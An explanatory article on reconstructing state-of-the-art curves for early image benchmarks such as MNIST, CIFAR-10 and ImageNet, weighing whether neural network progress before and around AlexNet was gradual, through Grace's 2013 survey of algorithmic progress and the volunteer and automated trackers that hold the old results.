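# Reconstructing state-of-the-art curves for early benchmarks to test whether neural network progress was gradual

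## What a state-of-the-art curve is and what it is asked to show

A state-of-the-art curve is a graph of the best result that anyone has reported on a fixed test up to each date. In artificial intelligence (AI), the tests are tasks such as reading handwritten digits or naming the object in a photograph. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples what to look for, took over image recognition in the few years after 2012. Curves for the early years of the field bear mostly on the dispute over whether these networks had been getting steadily better for a long time or improved more or less at once.

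### From test scores to a curve

A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. For image recognition, the dataset consists of pictures that people have labelled, for example as a seven or a leopard. Its makers split it into a training set and a test set. Researchers build and tune their systems on the training set. The score comes only from the test set, which holds pictures the system was not trained on, because a program could get every training picture right by memorising it. The score is usually an error rate, the share of test pictures that the system labels wrongly, so most of these curves fall as methods improve.

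Keeping the two sets apart is difficult in practice. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes a 2011 traffic-sign contest whose first round ran online. Teams could submit repeatedly and learned a little about the test set from each score, and the results kept improving. The organisers eventually capped resubmissions at ten, and teams could not probe the test set this way in the final round.

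Suppose now that five groups publish results on an invented benchmark.

| Year | System | Test error | Running best | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A | 30% | 30% | yes |
| 2003 | B | 28% | 28% | yes |
| 2004 | C | 29% | 28% | no |
| 2006 | D | 25% | 25% | yes |
| 2008 | E | 15% | 15% | yes |

The running best is the lowest error so far, and a record is a result better than every earlier one in the series. System C may have been good work, but it set no record, so it does not change the curve. The curve plots the running best against the year. It starts at 30% in 2001, stays flat until 2003, drops to 28%, stays flat until 2006, and so on, never rising. A long flat stretch does not show whether attempts failed or nobody tried.

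Four image benchmarks matter most to the dispute. MNIST is a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. Researchers have competed on it since 1998, and by 2012 the best systems got only about two dozen of the test images wrong.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as birds, cats and planes. Objects often look blurry at that size, but people still recognise nearly all of them.

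PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest, held from 2005 to 2012, in recognising objects in ordinary photographs. It eventually covered twenty kinds of object, and one photograph could contain several of them. In one event, entrants had to name each object and mark its location.

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Its yearly contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training photographs.

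### Engineered methods and neural networks

An engineered method is a system whose features or rules people mostly designed. A team from the University of Jena used one at the 2012 ImageNet contest, in the event for telling dog breeds apart. Heads are the easiest part of a dog to find, so the team included a routine that searched each picture for circles, which might be eyes or noses, and kept sets of three that formed a triangle. It found many heads but failed on dogs with dark fur. The team described the routine on ImageNet's 2012 results page.

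Oxford's entry was another of the engineered ones that year. It began with SIFT, a hand-designed method for summarising a small patch of an image by the directions of the edges in it. The team added colour statistics and combined the summaries of all the patches into a Fisher vector, which is a very long list of numbers. The system learned little from labels until the next step, when a fairly simple classifier used the training set to work out how much weight to give each number.

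A neural network can start from the raw pixels. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the outputs of units in the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers, a little at a time, to reduce the errors on the training set, so the network learns its features as well as how to use them. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes its feature extractors as "neither carefully designed nor pre-wired".

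People still choose how many layers a network has, and engineered methods also learn in their last step, so the difference is one of degree, though it seemed greater at the time. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

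### ImageNet in 2012 and the years before

The 2012 ImageNet contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the right label was not among a system's five guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now called AlexNet. It had 60 million adjustable weights and took about a week to train on two graphics cards. Their best entry, which used extra ImageNet pictures in training, had an error of 15.3%, and their entry without them had 16.4%. The best rival, an engineered system from a team at the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives AlexNet's margin as about eleven points, but it is about ten if the entry without extra pictures is used. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%. The best published result on the 2010 test set had since improved to 25.7%, and AlexNet reduced it to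 17.0%. Within a year or two computer vision researchers had largely switched to neural networks, and by 2015 the winning error was 3.57%.

Many papers start the history of deep learning with AlexNet in 2012. *Dissipative Learning* (2026), a work on learning theory, says the deep learning revolution "began with AlexNet". *Synergizing Deep Learning and Full-Waveform Inversion* (2025), on seismic imaging, describes neural networks before 2012 as "apparently an academic pursuit". Both papers cover this history in a few lines of background, which is probably how most readers learn it.

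Schmidhuber's survey reports that neural networks won three handwriting contests in 2009, in French, Arabic and Farsi. In the final of the 2011 traffic-sign contest, a group of networks had an error rate of 0.56%, about half that of human test subjects and a sixth that of the best non-neural method. Schmidhuber calls the fast graphics-card networks behind that win a breakthrough in efficient coding, not a scientific one, because much of the design was already old.

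In February 2012, months before the ImageNet result, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported records on several small benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best earlier error by others | New error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 11.21% |
| Traffic signs | 1.69% | 0.54% |
| NORB (photographs of toys) | 5.00% | 2.70% |
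| Chinese characters (scanned) | 10.01% | 6.5% |

Schmidhuber is describing his own group's work here and has a stake in the earlier date, but these results do refute the idea that neural networks had achieved nothing in image recognition before AlexNet. It is less clear that they show steady progress. The error on CIFAR-10 fell by 39% relative to the earlier result, about as large in proportion as AlexNet's lead over its closest rival, so this could just as well be a sudden jump that came some months before AlexNet.

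MNIST is an even odder case, because neural networks set records throughout, but their error rate barely fell for seven years and then dropped quickly. They reached 0.40% in 2003, 0.39% in 2006 and 0.35% in 2010. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 0.31% in March 2011, and the same group reached 0.27% later that year and 0.23% in 2012. The whole improvement from 0.40% to 0.23% is tiny, seventeen digits out of ten thousand. The table's comparison with "others" also leaves out the group's own earlier records, so the last step appears as a 41% cut in error from 0.39% rather than a 15% cut from the group's own 0.27%.

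A more basic disagreement is whether results on small benchmarks predicted results on large ones. The traffic-sign networks worked on images 48 pixels across, compared with 256 for ImageNet, and a good score on traffic signs did not guarantee a good score on ImageNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues credit the people who spent years developing this kind of network, but they call the big labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". If they are right, progress looked sudden partly because of the benchmarks. The networks' potential could have grown for years while no benchmark was large enough to reveal it. One could equally reply that potential nobody can use is not yet progress, and that the networks needed the big dataset for training as well as testing.

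### A jump, a change of slope, or neither

A curve can distinguish a jump in level from a change in pace, a difference that the phrase "gradual or sudden" obscures. In the invented table, System E reached 15% in 2008, ten points below System D. The record had been falling by one point a year, and at that pace it would have reached 23% by 2008. If the record then goes back to falling by one point a year, to 14% in 2009 and 13% in 2010, System E was a jump in level. The field keeps its eight-point gain over the old trend but moves no faster than before.

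Suppose instead that the next records are 10% in 2009 and 5% in 2010. The record has then fallen by five points a year since System D, so the curve shows a change of slope, and System E is only the first point on the steeper line. Nobody looking at the curve in 2008 could have told the two cases apart. If System E had scored 23%, the curve would show steady progress, however famous System E later became.

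All three shapes appear in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected records for 38 trends. The group calls a jump ahead of the past trend a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. By that measure, nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. The land speed record shows a changed slope. It never jumped more than ten years ahead of a single straight trend, but soon after the first jet-propelled car, its rate of increase rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. A jump and a new slope can also occur together. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead in 1956, and the record then climbed about eight times as fast as before.

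Chess programs are the closest thing AI has to a case of steady progress. Between 1984 and 2018, their best rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. It did jump by slightly more than five years' worth in 2007, so whether the progress counts as steady depends on how large a jump one allows.

ImageNet alone cannot show whether the 2012 result continued a trend or broke from one, because the contest was only two years old. The shape of its curve also depends on which results are included. *Introduction to Computer Vision* lists winning errors of 28.2% for 2010, 16.4% for 2012 and 6.7% for 2014. These fall almost on a straight line, dropping about twelve points and then about ten. But between the 2010 and 2012 contests, engineered methods reached 25.7% on the 2010 test set, and adding that result turns the line into a gentle slope followed by a steep drop. Establishing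 the trend before AlexNet therefore requires older benchmarks with longer records.

Forecasters care whether progress was gradual because the answer bears on how much warning people would get of advanced AI. AI Impacts argues that if such systems arrive through a large discontinuity, they are more likely to come sooner than predicted and to shift power abruptly, and research should go into how to prepare or be warned. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas) adds that scenarios in which one party gains a decisive advantage, or in which everything depends on a single deployment, arguably require a large jump. Under steady progress, it is reasonable to forecast by extending the existing trend line. A change of slope, like a jump, would make that forecast wrong,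 but the error would grow year by year and people could notice it.

AI Impacts is not convinced that advanced AI will bring a large jump, mainly because large jumps are rare in technology generally. It studied 38 trends chosen because they were likely to contain such jumps, but found only ten events that put a trend more than a century ahead and clearly broke with earlier progress. Evidence of a substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure people were already working to improve, would raise its estimate. The obvious candidate is AlexNet's 2012 result on ImageNet. AI Impacts calculated that this result was less than ten years ahead of trend, but it had only two years of earlier contest results from which to estimate the trend.

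## The 2013 survey of algorithmic progress

In August 2013, ten months after AlexNet's win, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, released *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of performance records from six areas of computing. It concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and to form a "relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Later writers on AI progress have quoted that phrase as a general finding about algorithms. Machine learning is one of the six areas, but the finding barely depends on the machine learning evidence, and that chapter includes a leading researcher's account of a jump in performance.

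### What Grace wanted to know

Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher at MIRI, wanted to know what would happen once software minds surpassed human ones. Their intelligence might then improve as quickly as their algorithms, so she looked at how quickly algorithms had improved in the past. If algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, a runaway improvement in AI might take about as long. She also asked whether progress is lumpy, because big jumps would give a small group a better chance of getting and staying ahead of its competitors.

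The survey covers programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), chess and Go, as well as the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The operations research is mostly mixed integer programming (MIP), which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Grace called the survey "a collection of first glances" and did not analyse the data at length.

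MIRI (2013) defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of computing hardware. For SAT, Grace could use contests that ran all the solvers on identical or nearly identical machines. For chess and Go, she estimated the improvement that faster hardware alone would have produced and attributed the rest to software. She found that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as hardware had.

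### Choosing problems before or after the progress

People tend to write about problems where progress was fast, so a collection of published reports can make progress look faster than it was. Grace's two sources on SAT illustrate how large this effect might be.

The SAT competition has run every year or two since 2002, and its organisers publish the time each solver took on each problem. Grace used 190,074 of these times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests. She summarises the improvement as 5–15% a year, but her tables show solving time falling by 12–29% a year, depending on the type of problem.

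Her other source is João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher who gathered solving times after the fact, on problems he selected to illustrate fast progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. He also listed a problem that no solver finished in any year. Selection probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two sources, since they cover different years and it is unclear what hardware Marques-Silva's times come from. Still, a reader who saw only his list would greatly overestimate ordinary progress, which amounts to tens of percent a year.

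Grace relies more on assessments that were planned before their results were known. She therefore considers competitions better evidence than retrospective analyses, and problems singled out early better than those chosen after some progress. She also considers why a report was written. Her physics chart comes from a document arguing for supporting large simulations, and she thinks its authors probably picked examples that show progress.

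Even a well-run competition can mislead, because researchers try to improve whatever it measures. Speech recognition is easier to measure in one fixed setting than across the range of settings in which it works, and performance in the fixed setting may improve faster than that range expands. Grace advises treating many of these estimates as optimistic rather than representative.

ImageNet passes half of this test. Its organisers fixed the pictures and the scoring before anyone knew that a neural network would win. But people who ask whether progress was sudden usually turn to ImageNet because of what happened there in 2012, so they are choosing the problem after the progress. A fairer approach would be to choose the benchmarks before looking at their curves.

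Grace did not choose her domains from such a list either. She focused on areas where improvement was easy to measure. A commenter in the release thread for *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* suspected that she had started "under the streetlight", where data were easiest to get.

### The machine learning chapter

The machine learning chapter does not follow MIRI's definition of progress. Its accuracy figures are not adjusted for hardware, so they reflect faster computers and larger training sets as well as better algorithms. State-of-the-art curves also combine these factors, so this does not rule out using the figures in the dispute over neural networks. The bigger problem is that the chapter consists mostly of charts reprinted from other people's slides and reports, plus some expert opinion.

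On speech recognition, Grace reprinted a 2009 chart from NIST, the US standards agency, which had tested systems on various transcription tasks. She also cited Roger K. Moore, a speech researcher. In 2003 Moore had extrapolated from studies in which errors fell by about the same amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. At that rate, a system would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings to transcribe broadcast news perfectly. By 2012 he thought progress was slowing and error rates on conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20–50%.

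Moore's error floor described the systems of his time well enough, but later systems got below it. In 2016 Microsoft researchers using neural networks reported that their system got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist in New York, wrote that software for vision and language tends to level off considerably below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. In an email to Chris Hallquist, who gathered information for the survey, he said that an almost trivial rule usually does surprisingly well at first. For example, a program that takes every pronoun to refer to the most recent possible candidate is right perhaps 75–80% of the time. A moderate amount of work then adds a notable improvement, and huge amounts of data and statistics add a bit more, after which "things get really tough".

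Davis's longest comparison starts with FRUMP, a program that a single graduate student wrote in 1979 to extract facts from news stories, with about 40% accuracy. He put systems 35 years later at about 65%. He admitted that the two numbers were not comparable and that he did not track such results systematically, so the comparison is an informed impression. He also acknowledged that "startling improvements" sometimes occur, citing the recent success of Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, which he mistakenly placed at PASCAL VOC instead of ImageNet.

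For parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, Grace listed actual numbers.

| Year | Reported accuracy | Same result as an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 60–77% | 23–40% |
| 1992 | 90% | 10% |
| 2005 | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 2007 | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| 2008 | 93.2% | 6.8% |

Accuracy leapt in three years and then rose only 3.2 points in the next sixteen, which looks like one of Davis's plateaus. But the error rate fell by about a third over those sixteen years.

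Neither reading is well supported, because the numbers measure different things. Grace took the 1992 figure from *Efficiency, Robustness, and Accuracy in Picky Chart Parsing* (Magerman and Weir, 1992), which presented its parser as more efficient than others while keeping "the accuracy of existing probabilistic parsers". If that description is right, accuracy had probably reached that level before 1992, and the list dates the leap too late.

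A companion paper, Magerman and Weir's *Probabilistic Prediction and Picky Chart Parsing*, reports 89% "first parse accuracy", apparently the share of sentences for which the parser's first answer was right. Later researchers usually reported a score called PARSEVAL, which gives partial credit for each phrase that a parser marks correctly.

The last three figures come from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who warned that the figures were not directly comparable either. *Parsing (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives 91.4% and 90.1% for what seem to be the 2005 and 2007 systems. Each is about half a point below the figure in Grace's list, and the list's whole gain from 2005 to 2008 is only 1.2 points. The page also has a 2006 result of 92.1%, a record that Grace's list omits.

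The translation evidence is even more limited, because it covers only two consecutive years, which cannot show whether a curve is smooth. Most teams that entered NIST's evaluations of Arabic-to-English or Chinese-to-English translation in both 2008 and 2009 scored better in the second year.

The face recognition data cover a longer period, and the best systems' error rate fell from one US government evaluation to the next. But the evaluations used three different datasets, so some of the fall may come from easier pictures. Funding also rose, with the US Department of Defense doubling its yearly spending on biometrics from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011.

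PASCAL VOC is the best evidence in the chapter by Grace's own rules. It was a planned contest, and in some years the organisers ran new entries on an earlier year's pictures to make results comparable. Her charts cover classification (whether a picture contains a given kind of object), detection (where the object is) and a few side events. Performance generally improved, but progress on detection was slow in 2011, and some scores were worse than the year before, which a running best would hide. However, these series span no more than five years and end just before neural networks took over.

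The chapter ends with two reports of jumps. Quoc Le and colleagues announced in 2012 that a large neural network had reached 15.8% accuracy on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories. They called this a 70% relative improvement, which implies that the earlier best was about 9.3%. Measured by error rate, the same result is a fall from about 90.7% to 84.2%, a relative improvement of only 7%. Grace warns early in the survey that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another, and the size of a jump also depends on the measure used.

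The other report is a 2013 email from Yann LeCun to Hallquist. LeCun called AlexNet's victory the "recent defining moment in computer vision". He wrote that the whole field was stunned to see 15% error when everyone else was getting 25%. He was not a neutral observer, since the winning method was, in his words, "my good old convolutional net". But his figures match the contest's results, and his explanation partly supports both sides of the dispute. He attributed the success to a very efficient program for graphics cards, a large dataset and eight months of trying tricks, all applied to a relatively well-established method.

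### How smooth the curve is

Grace's conclusions list only chess, Go and factoring as areas that make fairly consistent progress over a few years. None of the evidence for these three involves neural networks, and progress in each looks somewhat uneven on closer inspection.

| Area | Average progress | Closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year over four decades | Nearly all the progress after 2006 came in one jump |
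| Go | One handicap stone a year over three decades | In one contest the record moved four stones in one year and none in three others |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | Computing time spent on a record rose about 10,000-fold after 1990 |
| SAT | 5–15% a year | Some problems barely changed in two years, while others took a tiny fraction of the earlier time |
| MIP | Speed doubled each year | Some software versions brought over five times as much progress as others |

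(Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.)

Chess also illustrates how a change in testing can distort a curve. A Swedish rating list shows a single jump around the end of 2008 and otherwise no clear progress between 2007 and 2012. The list's organisers had just switched to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. The Swedish list alone isn't enough to separate the two causes, but two other lists also jumped at about that time without changing computers, so the new program accounts for part of the rise.

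Averaging makes curves smoother too. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, extended Grace's work on MIP and found that solvers doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute the steadiness partly to the measure combining 1,892 problems of varying difficulty. A solver may suddenly become able to solve a few of those problems with little effect on the total.

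The headline therefore reasonably describes chess, Go and factoring over several years at a time, but it is not evidence that neural networks improved smoothly. For machine learning, Grace concluded that many areas were making "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, with some faster progress in vision.

### Hanson and the forecasters

The economist Robin Hanson used a draft of the survey two months before its release. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he found it odd that algorithms seem to improve about as fast as hardware, given that huge companies make the hardware and "many small artisans" make the algorithms. He thought the best explanation was that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but most are hard to explore until computers get faster. He later added a variant in which people already know of the better algorithms,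 but these do not work on small machines. LeCun's account of AlexNet fits this variant well.

The coincidence may be partly due to selection. Hanson quotes an example in which computers came to solve a production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 15 years, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 43,000. Grace appears to discuss the same case, and she thinks someone very likely chose it to show large speedups. If writers prefer examples in which algorithms kept up with hardware, the two will seem to improve together. For SAT, however, later evidence supports rough equality. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test, of a kind Grace had proposed, in which modern solvers on old hardware solved about as many problems as old solvers on modern hardware.

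Forecasters who used the survey attached more and more caveats to it. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the comparison with hardware "with low confidence" and notes that the findings predate the recent progress in machine learning. Hernandez and Brown repeat Grace's warning about optimistic estimates and add that most of the numbers required a lot of judgement. Their own measurement for neural networks starts with AlexNet in 2012, so it doesn't cover earlier years. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

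Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), an influential forecast of when AI would reach human level, made only light use of the survey. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her reasons for not examining it in detail: Grace had written it largely before the deep learning boom, it mostly covered other tasks, and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed.

Cotra relied on someone else's reading of the survey, according to which the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months. She combined this with Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months, assumed somewhat slower progress, and arrived at about 30% a year. The true figure for 2020–2025 was about 200%. Her forecast centred on the 2050s and now looks about twenty years too late, which Astral Codex Ten blames mainly on this error. Grace's survey contributed little to the error, since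 Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown.

### A wider count from textbooks

Grace's survey seems to be the only one of its kind from 2013. Cotra knew of only one other paper that tried to quantify algorithmic progress systematically, Hernandez and Brown's, though she had not searched the literature thoroughly. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a much larger study, cites no other survey from 2013.

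Sherry and Thompson dealt with selection bias by using problems that textbook authors had thought important enough to discuss. They listed the problems in 57 textbooks, covering eleven subfields and each decade since the 1960s for which a book existed, then traced the history of each problem through more than 1,137 research papers. This produced 113 families of algorithms, with each family solving a single problem. Slow-moving problems were much more likely to be included than they would be in a collection of success stories.

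About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. On inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware. On inputs of a billion, those figures were 28% and 43%. Because the rates vary so widely, Hanson's coincidence largely disappears.

Sherry and Thompson also disagree with Grace about the shape of progress. They write that hardware improved smoothly but algorithms have "large, but infrequent improvements". One of their examples is finding which stretch of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander had a method whose number of steps grew with the cube of the list's length. He soon found one whose steps grew with the square, which is a million times faster on a list of a million numbers. Two more improvements came by 1982, and there have been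 none since.

This jagged shape comes partly from how Sherry and Thompson count improvements. They count a new algorithm only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the input than before. A solver could double in speed with every release for twenty years without being counted, and Grace found yearly gains of this kind for MIP. Sherry and Thompson also include only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes chess programs and image classifiers. The jumps they found and Grace's smooth curves can therefore both be accurate, but neither shows how neural networks improved.

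In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Grace's question about language models, namely whether many small improvements or a few large ones had driven progress. Two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, to the Transformer. The other was a better balance between network size and the amount of training text.

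The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation a developer uses. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM at the low end of the experiments, 29 times less at a higher level of performance, and an estimated 77 times less at the scale of 2017. Developers have raised their spending on computation fairly steadily, so one large invention can produce a smooth curve of gains over years rather than a single jump.

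## The trackers and archives that hold the old results

Grace mostly reprinted other people's charts, but drawing a new curve for MNIST or CIFAR-10 requires the individual results and their dates, which are scattered over hundreds of papers. Volunteers and companies have gathered many of them in trackers, which are public tables or sites of benchmark results. Later trackers include results copied from earlier ones, so a new curve can still contain gaps and mistakes from a table that a single volunteer checked years ago.

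### Two volunteers

On 27 February 2011, Hao Wooi Lim posted a table of published CIFAR-10 results on his blog. He ranked papers by accuracy and listed each paper's title, year and number of citations. He kept adding papers until about the end of 2015. The only outside check was the comment section, where Lim learned of a paper that reached 82% from a reader called rodrigob and added it.

Lim's short remarks are sometimes more useful than his ranking. He listed a 2012 paper, *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, at 85.02%, and noted that it reached 90.5% with shifted and mirrored copies of the training pictures. Cireşan and colleagues had already reached 88.79%, so only the 90.5% result set a record. A later tracker lists the paper at 90.5% without mentioning the added copies.

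The commenter was almost certainly Rodrigo Benenson, a computer vision researcher who built a larger tracker known as "Are we there yet?". On the site, titled *Who is the best at X ?*, he credits Lim's blog as an inspiration and complains that too many papers omit the best-performing methods. Anyone could send him a result, old or new, and dozens of people did. Benenson checked every entry once and warned that he might have made mistakes.

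He collected 50 results for MNIST, 49 for CIFAR-10 and 116 for nine other benchmarks. Each entry gave the score, the paper, and where and when it appeared. He did not try to be complete, and referred readers to MNIST's own page for more results.

### The EFF notebook

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, started a more ambitious tracker in 2017. EFF wanted to know how much of the excitement about AI reflected real progress, and which kinds of AI it should start dealing with on legal, political and safety grounds. The tracker, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* by Eckersley and Nasser, was a notebook, a web page that combines text, program code and the charts the code draws. It recorded a date, a method, a score and a source for each result.

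Anyone could propose additions. Eckersley and Nasser asked mainly for results at or near the best of their day, though they accepted others that gave a sense of the field. They asked contributors to date each result by the first version of the paper that contained it, but admitted they had not checked this carefully for roughly their first hundred results. Contributors who had checked a date were asked to link to the exact version of the paper, so that others could tell which dates still needed checking.

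Much of the data came from existing collections, including Benenson's site, Grace's survey and the Swedish chess list. Eckersley and Nasser used a script to import Benenson's tables. Their MNIST table has 50 rows, as many as Benenson's, so the script probably copied it in full. The table starts in 2002, four years after researchers began competing on MNIST, probably because Benenson had left the older results on the dataset's own page.

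The script also had to supply dates. Benenson usually gave only a conference and a year, so the project kept a list of conference dates. Many rows are dated 1 July, presumably a placeholder for cases where only the year was available.

The notebook is missing most of the early CIFAR-10 results. Lim's table has sixteen from 2010 and 2011, and the eight from 2010 range from 65.3% to 79.6%. The notebook has only two from before 2012, at 79.6% and 80.0%, and dates both July 2011. A curve based on it therefore omits the whole climb to 79.6%, which is the kind of earlier trend at issue in the dispute over neural networks. It also omits results of 81.5% and 82% from 2011, so the 88.79% that Cireşan and colleagues reached in 2012 looks two points further ahead than it was. Either Benenson never had these results or the script lost them. It would be odd for him not to have had them if he was the one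 who told Lim about the 82% paper.

The script's log records the loss of PASCAL VOC results. Under the heading "AWTY, not yet imported" (AWTY stands for "Are we there yet"), it lists 34 detection results, each after the word "Skipping". Benenson gave these scores as mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a system finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. The log also lists five results for another task, in percent, without the word "Skipping", so the script may have skipped the detection results because it couldn't read mAP as a unit.

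| PASCAL VOC pictures | Training data allowed | Results skipped | Range of scores (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Contest pictures only | 17 | 22.7–43.7 |
| 2007 | Any | 3 | 29.0–59.2 |
| 2010 | Contest pictures only | 10 | 25.0–40.4 |
| 2010 | Any | 3 | 33.1–53.7 |
| 2011 | Contest pictures only | 1 | 40.6 |

Benenson's results on the 2007 pictures would have been useful because, unlike Grace's PASCAL VOC charts, they continue through the switch to neural networks. Engineered methods had reached 43.7 by 2012, and R-CNN, which used a neural network, reached 58.5 in 2014. R-CNN had extra training pictures, so the two scores are not fully comparable, but few other series cover both periods with the same test.

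Eckersley and Nasser entered the ImageNet results by hand, and some of those need care too. Their 2014 entry is VGG, with an error of 7.4%, although the winning error that year was 6.7%. For 2015 they kept a result of 4.58% and listed its method only as "withdrawn". Anyone computing the running best from the scores alone would count it as a record.

The chess table's rating of 2725 for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, comes from a page on Quora, a question-and-answer site. No program on the Swedish list passed that rating until 2002, so the table's running best is flat for five years. If one score in a running best is too high, it hides every real improvement below it.

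The notebook's image recognition tables end in July 2017. EFF had also published all the data in a single machine-readable file, which made it easy for a successor to take over.

### Papers with Code

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018, according to Coursera. The site linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked results in a leaderboard for each benchmark. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019.

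Papers with Code imported EFF's data. Its *sota-extractor* (2018) is a set of programs that gather results tables others had shared under free licences. The documentation for these programs includes a command for converting EFF's results and calls the notebook a "great report". The other sources were NLP-progress (a hand-compiled collection of language results) and the leaderboards of individual benchmarks. Papers with Code (2019) confirmed that part of its full dataset came from these sources.

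An MNIST result could therefore pass from a volunteer to Benenson, then by script to EFF, and by another script to Papers with Code. Benenson's is the only known check on it. If all three trackers agree on a number, that may be one piece of evidence rather than three. The PASCAL VOC results that EFF's script skipped could not have reached Papers with Code by this route, though someone may have added them separately.

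Papers with Code stored each result in a fixed format, with the names of the model and the paper, links to any available code and trained model, one or more scores, and the paper's date "if available". The format had no field for remarks like Lim's, so there was no easy way to note in a table that a score depended on shifted and mirrored training pictures.

Anyone could contribute to the site, which helped it grow far beyond what Benenson could have checked alone but also made errors likely. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes problem reports on software projects, lists user complaints about the data such as "Wrong date in experiment" and "Compressed data dump is outdated". By one estimate the site still held only about a third of record results, but that was enough for researchers to sort thousands of its curves by shape.

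### Programs that read results

Typing in results by hand is slow, so the Papers with Code team also wanted software to do it. *AxCell* (2020) describes the system the site used. It works from a paper's LaTeX source, the text file used to generate the finished document, because rows and columns are easier to recover from the source than from a printed page.

The program first classifies each table as presenting a paper's main results, comparing variants of the authors' own method, or having nothing to do with performance. Next it labels the cells by their role, such as the name of a dataset or a method, and distinguishes the authors' new method from the comparison methods, the older systems that a paper reports beside its own. Finally it uses the table and the surrounding text to match each score to a leaderboard. The authors may explain which version of a dataset they used only in a sentence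 many pages away.

*AxCell* reports an F1 score of 25.8 on a collection of language-processing papers, against 7.5 for the best earlier system. F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the extracted results that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the results in the papers that the program finds. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the papers contain 100 results and the program also extracts 100. An F1 of 25.8 then means that about 26 are correct, about 74 are wrong, and about 74 real results are missed. A program that extracted fewer results could get the same F1 with a precision of 50% and a recall of 17%. Either program would be far too inaccurate to build curves without human review. At Papers with Code, people reviewed the program's suggestions.

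The score is so low partly because every part of a result has to be right. A program that identifies the task, the dataset, the metric (the scoring rule) and the score correctly 90% of the time each would get only about 66% of complete results right, if its mistakes were independent. *MetaLead* (2026) found the same difficulty in modern language models when it tested them on hand-compiled leaderboards without giving them examples to learn from. The models were good at finding individual items, but combining the items correctly "remains challenging".

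Extraction is probably even harder for the papers that matter to the dispute over neural networks, because many vision papers from the 2000s survive only as PDFs, without the source files that *AxCell* needs. Wrong extractions also do more damage to a running best than to an average. A mistake that makes a result look worse, such as reading 95% accuracy as 95% error, doesn't change the curve. But attaching a score from an easier dataset to a harder one can create a false record.

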